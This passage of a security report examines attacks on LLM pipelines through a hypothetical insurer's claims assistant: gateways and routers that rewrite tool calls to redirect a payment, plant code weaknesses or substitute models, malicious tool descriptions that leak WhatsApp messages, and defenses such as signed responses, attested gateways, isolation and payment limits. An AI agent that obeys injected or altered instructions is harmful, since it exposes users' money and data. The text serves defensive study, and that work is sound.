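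Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues completed their 2026 paper. In November 2026, the summary of Fogel and Hofman's talk still described the template as the one component that Hugging Face's scanners don't check. Pillar has an interest in pointing out this gap because it sells a product that detects altered templates, but the November cases support the claim. An outside researcher found the five repositories, and Hugging Face removed them after a report. LM Studio doesn't appear to have announced any change.

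## Altered requests and responses between application and model

An attacker who controls the gateway can change the request on its way to the model or the answer on its way back. This can lead to a wrong payment on a claim even if the insurer's prompt, documents, template and model are all genuine. In the earlier formula, the model may compute y correctly while the application receives a different answer, y′.

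### Why the gateway sees everything in plain text

An encrypted connection protects data only between its two ends. When an application uses a gateway, its connection ends there. The gateway decrypts the request, reads the name of the model, attaches the provider's key and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The answer returns through the gateway in the same way. While the gateway handles a request, it holds the prompt, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and any password they contain as readable text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is how such a server is meant to work.

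The gateway's operator can see the application's requests and the model's responses because the customer has entered the gateway's address in the application's settings. An attacker elsewhere on the network would have to break the encryption or forge a certificate to see them.

Gateways run by strangers are usually called routers or relays. Many people use them because they are cheaper or because a provider doesn't serve their country. These services can buy access from each other. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses an aggregator, the aggregator uses the routing service OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company that runs the model. All four can read the whole exchange, but the developer chose only the reseller.

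### A payment changed on its way back

A model's answer can contain words for people to read and an action for the application to carry out. Call these w and a, so that y = (w, a). When the insurer's assistant handles the claim for the dented car door, an intruder in the gateway could change the action as follows:

1. The model scores the claim at 0.12. It explains that the repair is covered and calls the payment tool with the claim number, an amount of $480 and the garage's account number.
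2. The answer reaches the gateway, which decrypts it.
3. The intruder replaces the account number with their own and leaves everything else alone.
4. The gateway encrypts the altered answer and sends it to the workflow builder.
5. The workflow checks that 0.12 is below 0.7 and passes the call to the tool server, which pays $480 to the intruder.

The altered call was valid in form, since it named a real tool and gave a real account number. The model's original output was correct, and the application followed its rules. Training the model to resist manipulation wouldn't have helped, because the attack didn't target the model.

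*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack of this kind as successful when the application carries out a different action a′ and everything people inspect afterwards looks much the same as it would have without the attack. The insurer's case meets both conditions, because the explanation still describes a covered repair and staff would have to compare account numbers to find the theft.

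The intruder could instead alter the request, for example by replacing the invoice's hand-corrected date with a clean one. The model itself would then give the claim a low score. The success of this method varies more because it depends on how the model responds to the changed input. In tests by Luo and colleagues, altered requests redirected agents in 98.9% of tasks on Agent Security Bench, compared with 89.1% for altered responses. But when the aim was to hide a security weakness in working code on APPS, a set of programming problems, altered requests never succeeded, while altered responses usually did.

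### Malicious routers in the wild

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for router operators who abuse their position between application and model. They bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each router on realistic tasks, executed every returned command in a sandbox and watched for unexpected connections and file changes. They also sent planted credentials through the routers and monitored whether anyone used them.

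| Behavior | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Led to the theft of planted cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 |

Nine of the 428 routers (2.1%) changed what an agent was about to do. The paid sample is too small to show whether paid routers are safer, because one case in 28 is compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 18%.

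A short test isn't enough, because two of the routers acted only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. At the insurer, where 50 claims arrive in about 72 minutes, a trial with 40 test claims would have found nothing wrong with it. The other altered only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking and the project used the programming language Rust or Go. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

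The 2.1% applies only to the routers in the study, not to gateways in general. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the free ones mainly used two open-source templates. The study excluded services for large companies. The changes it found targeted commands and software packages on developers' computers, so the study is evidence that operators tamper with tool calls, but not that anyone has redirected an insurer's payments this way.

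### Honest gateways that someone else controls

A company can avoid malicious operators by running its own gateway, but an intruder who breaks in, for example with a stolen master key, can see the same traffic a malicious operator would. The application can't tell the two situations apart, but they call for different responses from the company. Checking an operator's reputation or signing a contract may deter a dishonest reseller, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who compromises an honest one. A company can examine and rebuild its own gateway after a compromise, while a customer of a malicious router can only stop using it.

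The hijacked versions of LiteLLM from March 2026 placed attackers' code between application and model in gateways run by honest operators. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems. The published analyses describe it stealing credentials, not changing responses.

An honest reseller can also unknowingly pass traffic to a compromised server. Liu and colleagues tested this with decoys. They first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in groups that router operators use. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which exposed more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The researchers couldn't always tell from the logs whether a router operator or someone else had reused the key.

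They then set up decoy relays with weak security on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Crosley reports over 40,000 unauthorized access attempts, many of which may have been routine scanning. Other services also began to send real users' traffic through the decoys. About 2 billion tokens passed through them, including 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and these exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a simple change to a command would probably have been enough for an attack. The users could not have known that their requests went through these servers.

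### Whether agents act on altered responses

When a router alters a tool call, the change takes effect only if the application carries out the call. Liu and colleagues built a test router and sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. For the two types that change a call's content, the altered calls arrived in a valid form in at least 99.6% of cases. Fewer attacks might succeed in practice, because a permission prompt or a sandbox could still stop the action.

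*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces altered responses to the actions that result. It tests 400 handwritten malicious changes, at four levels of subtlety, on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The last column of the table shows what each level would look like at the insurer.

| Level | What the router does | Equivalent at the insurer |
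|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discards the answer and sends only a malicious tool call | A payment call arrives without an explanation |
| 2 | Keeps the answer and adds a malicious call | A second payment follows the genuine one |
| 3 | Adds the call and rewrites the explanation to match | The explanation mentions and justifies both payments |
| 4 | Generates a new answer word by word, steering the model toward the malicious call | The whole answer leads naturally to the false payment |

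Without extra safeguards, none of the four agents resisted at any level. The crudest change worked as well as the subtlest, so polishing the explanation matters mainly if a person or another program reviews the answer. Level 4 is also harder to carry out because the router has to combine the model's word probabilities from two versions of the prompt. Many commercial providers don't offer full access to these probabilities, so the method probably suits open-weight models better.

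Fu and colleagues then added two safeguards to Claude Code: a list of permitted actions and a second model that reviewed each response. Both helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack.

Developers may not notice the damage. Luo and colleagues used real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, and had a relay rewrite part of each fix to add a security weakness. The weakness appeared in 69.0% of 60 attempts across five models, compared with 10.5% without an attack. In one case, Claude Code wrote a safe one-line fix, and the relay changed it so that a website would display a visitor's text without removing dangerous code from it. All the tests still passed, and Claude Code reported the bug as fixed.

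The study's introduction overstates the Django result when it says the attack succeeded in 69.0% of cases "with public tests still passing". Only 51.7% of the altered fixes passed their tests, so the share that passed and were also insecure can't be higher than that. The 99.7% figure for APPS covers only solutions that passed the tests. Across all APPS tasks, the attack succeeded in 72.6%, which is still a high rate for a change that reviewers can easily miss. If the insurer's developers use a coding agent through the same gateway as the claims assistant, an intruder could use this method to plant a weakness in the claims software.

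### What 20 relays delivered

In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues examined services closer to what a small company might buy. They tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Half charged less than the official price, and half charged the same or more. The researchers asked each relay 25 questions per model, five times each, and compared the answers with the official service's. They repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later.

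In the first round, seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if price made no difference, so the link with price is plausible but not established. Some differences were large. One cheap relay got 41% of the questions for Claude Opus 5 right, while the official service got them all right.

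The results also changed over time. Of the 35 retested combinations of relay and model, seven moved into or out of the group with measurable differences. One relay that charged the official price matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round, then scored about 25 percentage points lower in the second. A company that tested this relay only before signing up could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

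Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 responses to requests for code and setup instructions and found no confirmed malicious additions. This result is consistent with the earlier router study. If 2.1% of relays were malicious, a sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. The requests were also separate questions, with no agent to carry out commands, so they wouldn't have triggered a router that acts only during unattended coding sessions.

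Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had explicitly turned tools off. None did so in the second, and the researchers never executed the calls. The cause is unknown. If the insurer's workflow requests only a fraud score but also receives a payment call, it needs to reject the call because its request didn't allow tool calls. An application that relies on the relay to enforce its settings might make the payment.

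In the billing tests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, a possible sign that the requests had been altered. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the relays had added their own instructions, which would change what the model reads, or had only inflated the count. At the six services that let them check their balance, the charges matched the reported tokens at the listed prices, and one of these services charged for the unexplained surplus. Checking an invoice against the price list would therefore not reveal the problem.

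The sample wasn't random. It included only relays that had an English interface, took cards or PayPal, and accepted small deposits, and the researchers sent every request from the United States. They don't accuse any relay of malicious conduct, because different settings or a disclosed backup model could explain some of the results.

### When another model answers

A gateway can also leave every message intact and send it to a different model. A dishonest reseller might do this to save money, and an intruder might do it to let certain claims through. The answer still carries the name of the model the customer requested, because the gateway fills in that field.

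Suppose an intruder sends a random quarter of the insurer's claims to a model as weak as version 6 in the earlier example, which catches 30 of every 50 fraudulent claims instead of 45. The insurer would then catch about 41 of the 50 fraudulent claims each day, nearly four fewer than before, and would miss more than 110 additional ones over a 30-day month. The registry would not change, and its "production" label would still point to version 7.

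Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models to learn how much substitution they could detect with their questions. The table shows how often the test flagged substitution in 1,000 simulations of each mixture.

| Official model and substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, partly Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
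| GPT-6 Astra, partly Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, partly GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A closely related model is much harder to detect. The test would almost always miss a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna. Even these results are optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions partly for how well they exposed these same substitutes.

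Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how well such tests work. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software tests are fundamentally unreliable, since they need many requests and miss subtle substitutions. Miao (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reports high detection rates with only 250 requests, using five test prompts and stored answers from 16 models. The two findings are compatible because Miao's main results concern complete substitution, which is easier to detect. Miao's test is therefore useful for catching a reseller that always serves a cheaper model, but weak against an intruder who redirects only one garage's claims. It can also flag a relay that uses the right model with different settings.

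Unlike a reseller's customer, the insurer runs the main model itself, so staff could send the same test claims directly to the model and through the gateway, then compare the scores. The comparison would miss a rule that affects only one garage unless the test included that garage's claims. Scores could also differ for an innocent reason, because the gateway switches to the backup model when the main one fails.

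### Screening, signatures and attested hardware

Researchers have proposed three main defenses against tampering in transit. Screening inspects each tool call for anything unusual. With signed responses, the provider attaches a cryptographic signature that the application verifies. An attested gateway runs its message-handling code in protected hardware, which can prove to the application what program it is running.

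| Defense | What it proves | What it can't prove | Measured overhead | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | That a call doesn't match known warning signs | That the model produced the call | 6.7% false alarms in one test | The application's owner |
| Signed responses | That the tool call is the one the provider signed for this request | That the unsigned text is genuine, or that the decision is right | 2.97 ms per call | The provider and the application's owner |
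| Attested gateway | That a known program carried the messages without changing them | That the provider ran the right model | About 6 ms per request | The gateway's operator and the application's owner |

**Screening** is the only one of the three that a company can introduce alone. Crosley reports that the screening method in *Your Agent Is Mine* caught 89.0% of simple changes to commands, but only about half of the changes that swapped one software package for another or waited for a trigger. At the same setting, it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. If each of the insurer's 1,000 daily claims led to a tool call, staff would have to review about 67 false alarms a day. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the method caught only 43.5% of simple changes and almost none of the swapped packages.

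Stricter rules did better in the same tests. They blocked all unapproved packages and all downloads from unapproved sites, which stopped every attack with 1.0% false alarms. But an attacker who knew the rules got past them every time by placing the malicious file on an approved site. All these figures come from artificial examples that the researchers generated.

The insurer's payment would be even harder to screen, because one account number looks much like another, while a malicious command may contain an odd web address. Luo and colleagues found similar limits to screening when a relay wrote plausible code. The best content filter they tried caught 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django fixes.

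**Signed responses** prove where a call came from, so it no longer matters how plausible an altered call looks. Email has a comparable system called DKIM, in which the sender's domain signs a message so that the recipient can detect changes made along the way. Luo and colleagues designed a version for tool calls, called sign-c. The provider signs

b = (session, turn, H(K(q)), H(K(a)))

where q is the request and a the action. K reduces each to a standard form, and H is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. For an action, the standard form contains the tool calls in order, with their names and values, and the reason the model stopped. A small program next to the application calculates b again from the message it received and rejects the call if the result doesn't match. In the car door example, the changed account number would produce a different fingerprint, and the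 gateway couldn't create a new signature without the provider's private key.

The provider needs to sign a standard form of the message because even uncompromised gateways often rearrange a message's fields or spacing. If the provider signed the exact message, the application would reject these harmless changes. A compromised gateway could also remove the signature, so the application must know in advance that the provider signs its responses. It must get both this information and the key for checking signatures through a route the gateway doesn't control.

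On AgentDojo, with Claude Opus 4.6, Luo and colleagues' attack succeeded in 74.6% of cases without a defense and in none with sign-c. Sign-c rejected none of 694 genuine responses, and its delay of 2.97 milliseconds was tiny compared with the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. However, the tests didn't include streamed responses or gateways that translate between providers' formats. Such translation is one of LiteLLM's main functions, so sign-c could reject more genuine responses in normal use.

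Sign-c also leaves ordinary text unsigned. If the insurer's model returns its fraud score as text, an intruder could still change 0.83 to 0.38 without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the insurer would have to put the score in a tool call or extend the signature to cover text. The signature doesn't cover the model's name either. Switching to another provider's model would fail because the key is different, but if a provider used one key for all its models, the gateway might be able to switch to a cheaper one unnoticed. Liu and colleagues propose a signature that includes the model's name, which would close this gap if the provider reported the name honestly.

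A valid signature doesn't mean that the decision was right. If someone has altered the system prompt in the prompt store, the provider will still sign the wrong payment that results. A signature also doesn't stop the gateway from reading passwords in a message. Sign-c's optional encryption layer hides the message but leaves the model's name readable so that the gateway can still forward the message.

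Adoption is the main obstacle. Luo and colleagues say that a user or provider can adopt sign-c alone, but a user gains nothing until the provider signs its responses. According to Crosley, *Your Agent Is Mine* found no major provider that signed tool calls. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* therefore proposes introducing protections in stages, each of which immediately benefits whoever adopts it, and describes a prototype that works with LiteLLM.

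The insurer could start signing responses without waiting for anyone else, because it is the provider of its own fine-tuned model. It could sign them on the machine that runs the model and keep the private key away from the gateway. Only responses from the commercial backup would remain unsigned, and for those the insurer would have to either accept unsigned payment calls or send the claims to staff.

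**Attested gateways** don't require any change by the provider. Xie and colleagues built one called AEGIS, which handles messages in an enclave, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. It works as follows:

1. The hardware calculates a measurement, which is a fingerprint of the program in the enclave.
2. It signs a statement that contains the measurement and the enclave's encryption key.
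3. A small program next to the application checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one for the published source code.
4. Only if they match does the application send its request, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer the same way.

The design treats the gateway's operator as the attacker, so it also protects against an intruder who takes over the operator's machine. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it blocked all four kinds of attack from *Your Agent Is Mine*, including the search for passwords in messages. An intruder who controls the machine outside the enclave can still see the length and timing of messages and choose the provider account. That machine also supplies the provider key to the enclave, so the intruder could probably steal the key, which is what most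 known intruders wanted.

The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe, so someone has to read the code and confirm that it produces the expected measurement. The part of AEGIS that handles messages has only 851 lines, which keeps this review manageable. To test whether a customer could delegate the review, Xie and colleagues planted ten errors in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. That is encouraging, but an agent that missed two of ten errors could also miss a deliberate backdoor. The guarantee holds only if the hardware is sound, and it doesn't cover attacks that infer secrets from the hardware's physical behavior.

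Because the enclave passes messages on unchanged, this kind of gateway loses some useful functions. AEGIS doesn't translate between providers' formats, and the machine outside the enclave receives only token counts, status and timing. The insurer's gateway could no longer copy full exchanges to the log store, so the application would have to.

Neither AEGIS nor sign-c proves which model the provider ran. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* proposes running the model itself in protected hardware, which could prove which model ran, with what the study calls a modest loss of speed. This would again depend on the provider, except for the insurer's own model.

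## Isolating the components

Isolation limits how far an intruder can get after breaking into one component of an LLM pipeline. Suppose the insurer runs all seven components on a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, and the components share one cloud service account that can read and change all their data. This setup is easy to build because nothing fails for lack of permission, but an intruder who takes over one component can take over the rest.

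Barriers between the components can prevent this, though each takes work to maintain. Truong-Le and colleagues call them containment controls because they limit the effects of an attack that has already succeeded. Their review of all kinds of safeguards found that strong protection was uncommon. A barrier can also be judged by which of the intruder's steps it would have blocked in real break-ins.

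### How far four break-ins reach

Four cases from the sections on entry serve as tests:

- **MLflow flaw:** an outsider makes the tracker fetch a credential from the cloud metadata service (CVE-2026-64849).
- **Langflow flaw:** a visitor runs code in the workflow builder through a public workflow (CVE-2026-33017).
- **LiteLLM hijack:** the gateway installs a malicious version of its own software.
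- **Malicious tool:** staff install a car parts lookup from a marketplace, and the workflow builder starts it on its own machine.

The table shows how many of the seven components the intruder can reach, including the first. A component counts as reached if the intruder can change what it stores or does, but not if they can only send it ordinary requests. Each row adds one barrier to those above it. The last column shows how many of the four break-ins expose the commercial provider's key.

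| Barrier added | MLflow flaw | Langflow flaw | LiteLLM hijack | Malicious tool | Provider key exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Separate networks | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Egress control, including the metadata service | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 of 4 |
| A short-lived identity for each component | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Sandboxes for code steps and tool servers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 4 |
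| A provider key the gateway can't read | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Read-only configuration | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 of 4 |

These counts come from the insurer's layout, not an experiment, and would differ at another company. They also don't measure harm. With the second barrier in place, the MLflow intruder can reach only the tracker, but could still move the "production" label there and change which model scores every claim.

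### Separate networks

Separate networks alone change nothing in the table, because all seven components still share an account. An intruder in any of them can get the account's credential from the metadata service and use it from their own computer through the cloud provider's public interface, without crossing the insurer's internal network. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, describes intruders taking cloud credentials this way after breaking into a LiteLLM gateway, and says gateways often have more cloud permissions than they need.

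Network separation becomes useful once the intruder can no longer take that route. Korczynski and Korczynski recommend denying every connection to and from each component by default, then allowing only those it needs. The insurer's workflow builder needs to connect to the prompt store, retrieval index, tool server and gateway, but not the tracker, so the Langflow intruder reaches six components instead of seven in the third row.

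Such a policy would have limited who could exploit the flaw in the tool server for Apache Pinot, which let anyone who could connect read every table. It would do little against the Langflow flaw that lets an attacker use an employee's login, because the malicious request comes from a browser that is allowed to connect.

The main drawback is upkeep. Whenever staff add or move a component, they have to work out which connections it needs, and a missing rule can look like a broken server.

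### Egress control and the metadata service

Egress control limits which outside addresses a component can contact. Microsoft (2026) recommends blocking everything by default and allowing only the model providers and other services that the component needs. The gateway intruder in Microsoft's investigation tried three ways to send out stolen credentials, one after another, in case any failed. A list of allowed destinations would have blocked all three, because it applies no matter which program makes the connection.

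The rule must also cover the metadata service, which a filter on internet traffic can miss because its address is internal. If the insurer's tracker can't contact the service, the MLflow flaw no longer gives an attacker a cloud credential, and the count falls from seven to one. Any program that used the service legitimately then needs another way to log in to the cloud.

Egress control would also have stopped the hidden program in the RAGFlow intrusion from sending provider keys to the attacker's server, although the program could still have captured each new key. Microsoft also recommends filtering domain name lookups, because intruders can hide data in the names they look up.

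However, an intruder may not need an outgoing connection. On Kestra, one intruder stored the collected data in the application's own key-value store, where anyone who could still use Kestra's interface could probably have read it. On one of Wiz's decoy gateways, an attacker returned the output of commands in the description of a nonexistent tool. In both cases the data could leave in replies to incoming requests, which egress rules normally allow.

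The malicious package in the LiteLLM hijack ran wherever someone installed it, including on developers' computers and build systems. The table counts only the seven production components, so the insurer would also need to apply the same rules to its build system, which has to download packages from more places.

If staff forget to list the backup provider's address, everything works until the insurer's own model fails, perhaps much later, and the gateway can't reach the backup.

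### A short-lived identity for each component

Even with the first two barriers, an intruder in the workflow builder can reach six components, because the shared account gives them full rights wherever the builder can connect. Through the gateway, they can also reach the log store. Separate identities remove most of this access:

1. The workflow builder starts and proves to an identity service which program it is and where it is running.
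2. The service issues a credential that is valid for, say, 15 minutes.
3. The credential lets the builder load prompts, search the index, call tools and send requests to the gateway. It gives no administrator rights over any of them.
4. The builder requests a new credential before the old one expires.

The Langflow intruder can now reach only the builder and the prompt store. As in the Databricks permissions described earlier, a login that can load prompts may also be able to replace them. An intruder who controls the hijacked gateway can still add false records to the log store, because the gateway has to write there.

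Short expiry times help most when a credential leaks and nobody notices. In LiteLLM's second hijack, the attacker used a master key 136 days after someone had published it. A 15-minute credential would have expired long before then. Short expiry times help much less against an intruder whose code is still running on the gateway, because that code can request a new credential as often as the gateway does.

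The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against using keys that never change or that several agents share, and against checking permissions only when a system starts. In its hypothetical example, a company connects an outside scheduling component to its customer support agent. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on permissions it checked earlier. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request would have given the company a chance to refuse the attacker's requests.

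That check adds a little time to each request, and the identity service becomes a new point of failure. If it is down for longer than the credentials last, the whole pipeline stops. Longer-lasting credentials reduce this risk but give a thief more time to use them.

### Sandboxes for code steps and tool servers

A sandbox limits which files, programs and connections a piece of software can use. In the table, it makes the biggest difference to the malicious car parts tool. Without a sandbox, the tool runs with the workflow builder's permissions, so it can read the builder's credentials and change the builder's files. In a sandbox, the tool can change only its own answers and description.

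OX Security recommends running services that use MCP in a sandbox and limiting their access to outside databases and keys, as 三木 (2026) reports in *「MCPにシステム的な脆弱性」とセキュリティ企業が指摘 Anthropicは仕様として修正を拒否*. Both measures are necessary, because a sandboxed payment tool still needs a login to the payment system. An attacker who hijacks the tool could use that login to take money, even if the sandbox protects the rest of the machine.

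Sandboxing only the code steps of a workflow wouldn't have contained the Langflow flaw, because the builder ran the visitor's code while turning the workflow into a program, before any of the steps began. To contain such a flaw, the insurer would have to run the entire building process in a sandbox that holds no long-lived credentials. The table covers the case where it hasn't.

The Kestra break-in shows how one convenient setting can undo a sandbox. Kestra was sandboxed in a container, but the operator had given it access to Docker's control socket, which lets programs manage every container on the machine. The intruder used the socket to read the other containers' settings. Removing Kestra's access to it would have prevented this, but any workflow that starts containers would then need another method. Network rules wouldn't have helped because the intruder went through the machine's own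 management software.

In the RAGFlow case, making the application's own files read-only would have stopped the intruder from altering its start-up code. The insurer would then have had to replace the whole container for every update instead of updating the application in place.

Sandboxes differ in strength. A container shares the core of the operating system with its host, so a flaw in that core can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape, but it needs more memory and usually starts more slowly. For a tool that the assistant calls on every claim, the insurer could avoid the delay by keeping one virtual machine running, but a compromised tool could then store information from one claim and use it on the next.

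### Keys the gateway can use but not reveal

A gateway normally has to hold the provider's key to attach it to each request. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an intruder who takes over LiteLLM can read the keys in its configuration, which are in plain text. The keys in its database are encrypted, but the intruder can also get the secret needed to decrypt them. If the gateway connects to tool servers, the intruder may find credentials for those too.

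Microsoft recommends moving provider keys from the program's environment settings to a managed secret store. This would have blocked the first step of the gateway break-in Microsoft investigated, in which the intruder read those settings. But if the gateway fetches the key and holds it in memory, an intruder who can run code there may still find it. Attackers read LiteLLM's master key from memory on Wiz's decoys.

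A separate key service closes this gap. The gateway sends its request to the service without a provider key. The service checks the gateway's identity, adds the key and forwards the request to a fixed provider address. It never returns the key to the gateway, so an intruder can't find it there.

The fixed address matters as much as the hidden key, because it would also have blocked CVE-2026-59823, the LiteLLM flaw that let users redirect the provider key to their own server.

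A key service wouldn't have protected the new keys in the RAGFlow case if staff had kept typing them into RAGFlow's settings page, where the hidden program could capture them. Staff would have to enter keys directly into the key service.

An intruder can also keep using the model through the gateway for as long as they have access. To cap the loss, Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. The key service would also have to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the gateway could ignore it there.

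However, the insurer has another server that can read every request to the provider in plain text, so this server should be small and do nothing else. Staff also have to update it whenever a provider changes its address or login method.

### Separating the right to run from the right to change

The components that process claims don't need to edit their own instructions. The insurer could therefore keep a separate release store that production can only read. It would hold the system prompt, chat template, workflow, gateway routes, tool descriptions and the number of the approved model version. A change would take four steps:

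1. An employee drafts a new prompt in the ordinary prompt store.
2. A second employee reads the change and approves it.
3. A release program, using an identity that no other component has, copies the approved prompt to the release store.
4. The workflow builder loads it from there with a credential that can't write.

This barrier stops the Langflow intruder from changing the prompt store that production uses, which reduces the count from two to one. The MLflow intruder can still move the "production" label in the tracker, but this doesn't affect production, which uses the version number in the release store.

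A read-only login would also have helped at McKinsey, where CodeWall claimed that an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's system prompts. The same flaw might still have exposed the prompts, but nobody could have used it to change them. The application would have needed a separate login to store chat messages.

The intruder created a new workflow on Kestra to run commands. A production copy that accepts workflows only from the release store would have rejected it. LiteLLM's gateway already rejects changes to settings declared in its configuration file, so the insurer could protect its routes by declaring them there and making the file read-only.

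None of this stops an attacker who can run code inside a component. A hijacked gateway can load the correct routes and still alter messages in memory.

A two-person approval rule only helps if the second person is hard to impersonate. In October, LiteLLM's attacker satisfied such a rule with two stolen tokens. Each approval at the insurer should therefore require something a thief can't copy from a server, such as a physical security key.

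In their analysis of Kubeflow's own development, Korczynski and Korczynski warn of what can go wrong without such a rule, such as a maintainer adding code directly to the main version, approving their own changes or altering an official release without oversight. The same risks apply to the insurer's release program, which becomes the most valuable target in the pipeline because only it can write to the store.

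Requiring a second employee slows changes, because that person may not be available until the next morning, whereas moving an alias can change the live prompt within about a minute. If the insurer let one person restore an earlier version in an emergency, an intruder could carry out the version 6 attack described earlier, returning to an old model that catches less fraud. It would be safer to let one person stop automatic payments in an emergency, since an intruder who misused that power would cause delays but couldn't get a claim paid.

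### Limits on payments

None of these barriers stops the workflow builder from calling the payment tool, because that is part of its job. The insurer therefore needs limits that still apply when the model's answer is wrong.

Where the limit is set determines who can remove it. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can remove a limit written there, and the model may not follow it anyway. An intruder who controls the workflow builder can remove a limit in the workflow, and one who controls the tool server can remove a limit in that server. The payment system is outside all seven components, so a limit there holds against a break-in at any of them, as long as none of them has a login that can change it.

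Suppose the payment system accepts at most $500 per claim from the assistant and at most $4,000 a day for any one garage. It pays only to the account on file for that garage and ignores any account number in the request. The intruder in "Altered requests and responses between application and model" replaced the garage's account number with their own, but under this rule the $480 would still go to the garage. The application could also detect the change by checking the provider's signature on the response, but paying only the account on file works even if the provider doesn't sign its responses.

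The limits can't tell an honest payment from a false one. If an altered prompt makes the model approve every claim from a dishonest garage, the most the insurer can lose is

L = D × min(n × m, C)

where D is the number of days before someone notices, n the garage's claims per day, m the limit per claim and C the garage's daily limit. With ten claims a day and a week's delay, L = 7 × min(10 × $500, $4,000) = $28,000. If the garage sends in 100 claims a day, the result is the same because the daily limit already applies. An intruder working with several garages could multiply the loss, so the insurer also needs a limit on its total automatic payments.

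Lower limits reduce the loss but create more work for staff. If the insurer lowers the limit per claim to $300, the maximum weekly loss from the original ten claims a day falls to $21,000. But staff must then handle every claim between $300 and $500, which might be 150 of the 1,000 daily claims.

The account numbers on file need protection too. The tool server has a login for the claims database, so if the numbers are stored there, an intruder could change them before making a payment. The insurer should keep them where the tool server can't edit them, and require a second person's approval and a short wait before anyone uses a new account. This will delay the first payment to an honest new garage.

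The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar problem with a hypothetical purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job. A payment limit would cap the loss even if nobody suspected the agent.

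### Keeping instructions apart from data

An agent can connect systems that the network keeps apart. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one application used two unconnected tool servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions influenced how the application used the trusted server, and the application disclosed the user's WhatsApp messages. The attack was also a rug pull, because the malicious description appeared only after the server's second use.

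A network rule can't prevent this, because the application legitimately connects to both servers. The insurer could use two agents. One would look up car parts and have no other tools. It would return only a price, and an ordinary program would check that the price is a number within a plausible range. The other agent would handle payments and never see the car parts server's description. This adds a second model call and prevents the lookup tool from explaining anything unusual about a part.

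Separation is harder when one model reads both the operator's instructions and a customer's invoice. The simplest method is to label outside text as untrusted, which helped models in Han's experiments, described earlier. In tests of three agent programs with five commercial models, Han also recorded whether the model refused an instruction or the agent program blocked the resulting action. This distinction helps in choosing barriers, because a low attack success rate may depend entirely on the model's refusals, which can change with the next version. Han designed the 1,000 test cases to produce a range of outcomes, so their success rates don't indicate how often real attacks would work.

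Warnings in the prompt can do more harm than good. The warning that Fogel and colleagues tested on Mistral 8B failed to stop many attacks and prevented the agent from completing any legitimate task.

A stricter design takes the choice of actions away from any model that reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called CaMeL that works this way. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the values the program needs from documents. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

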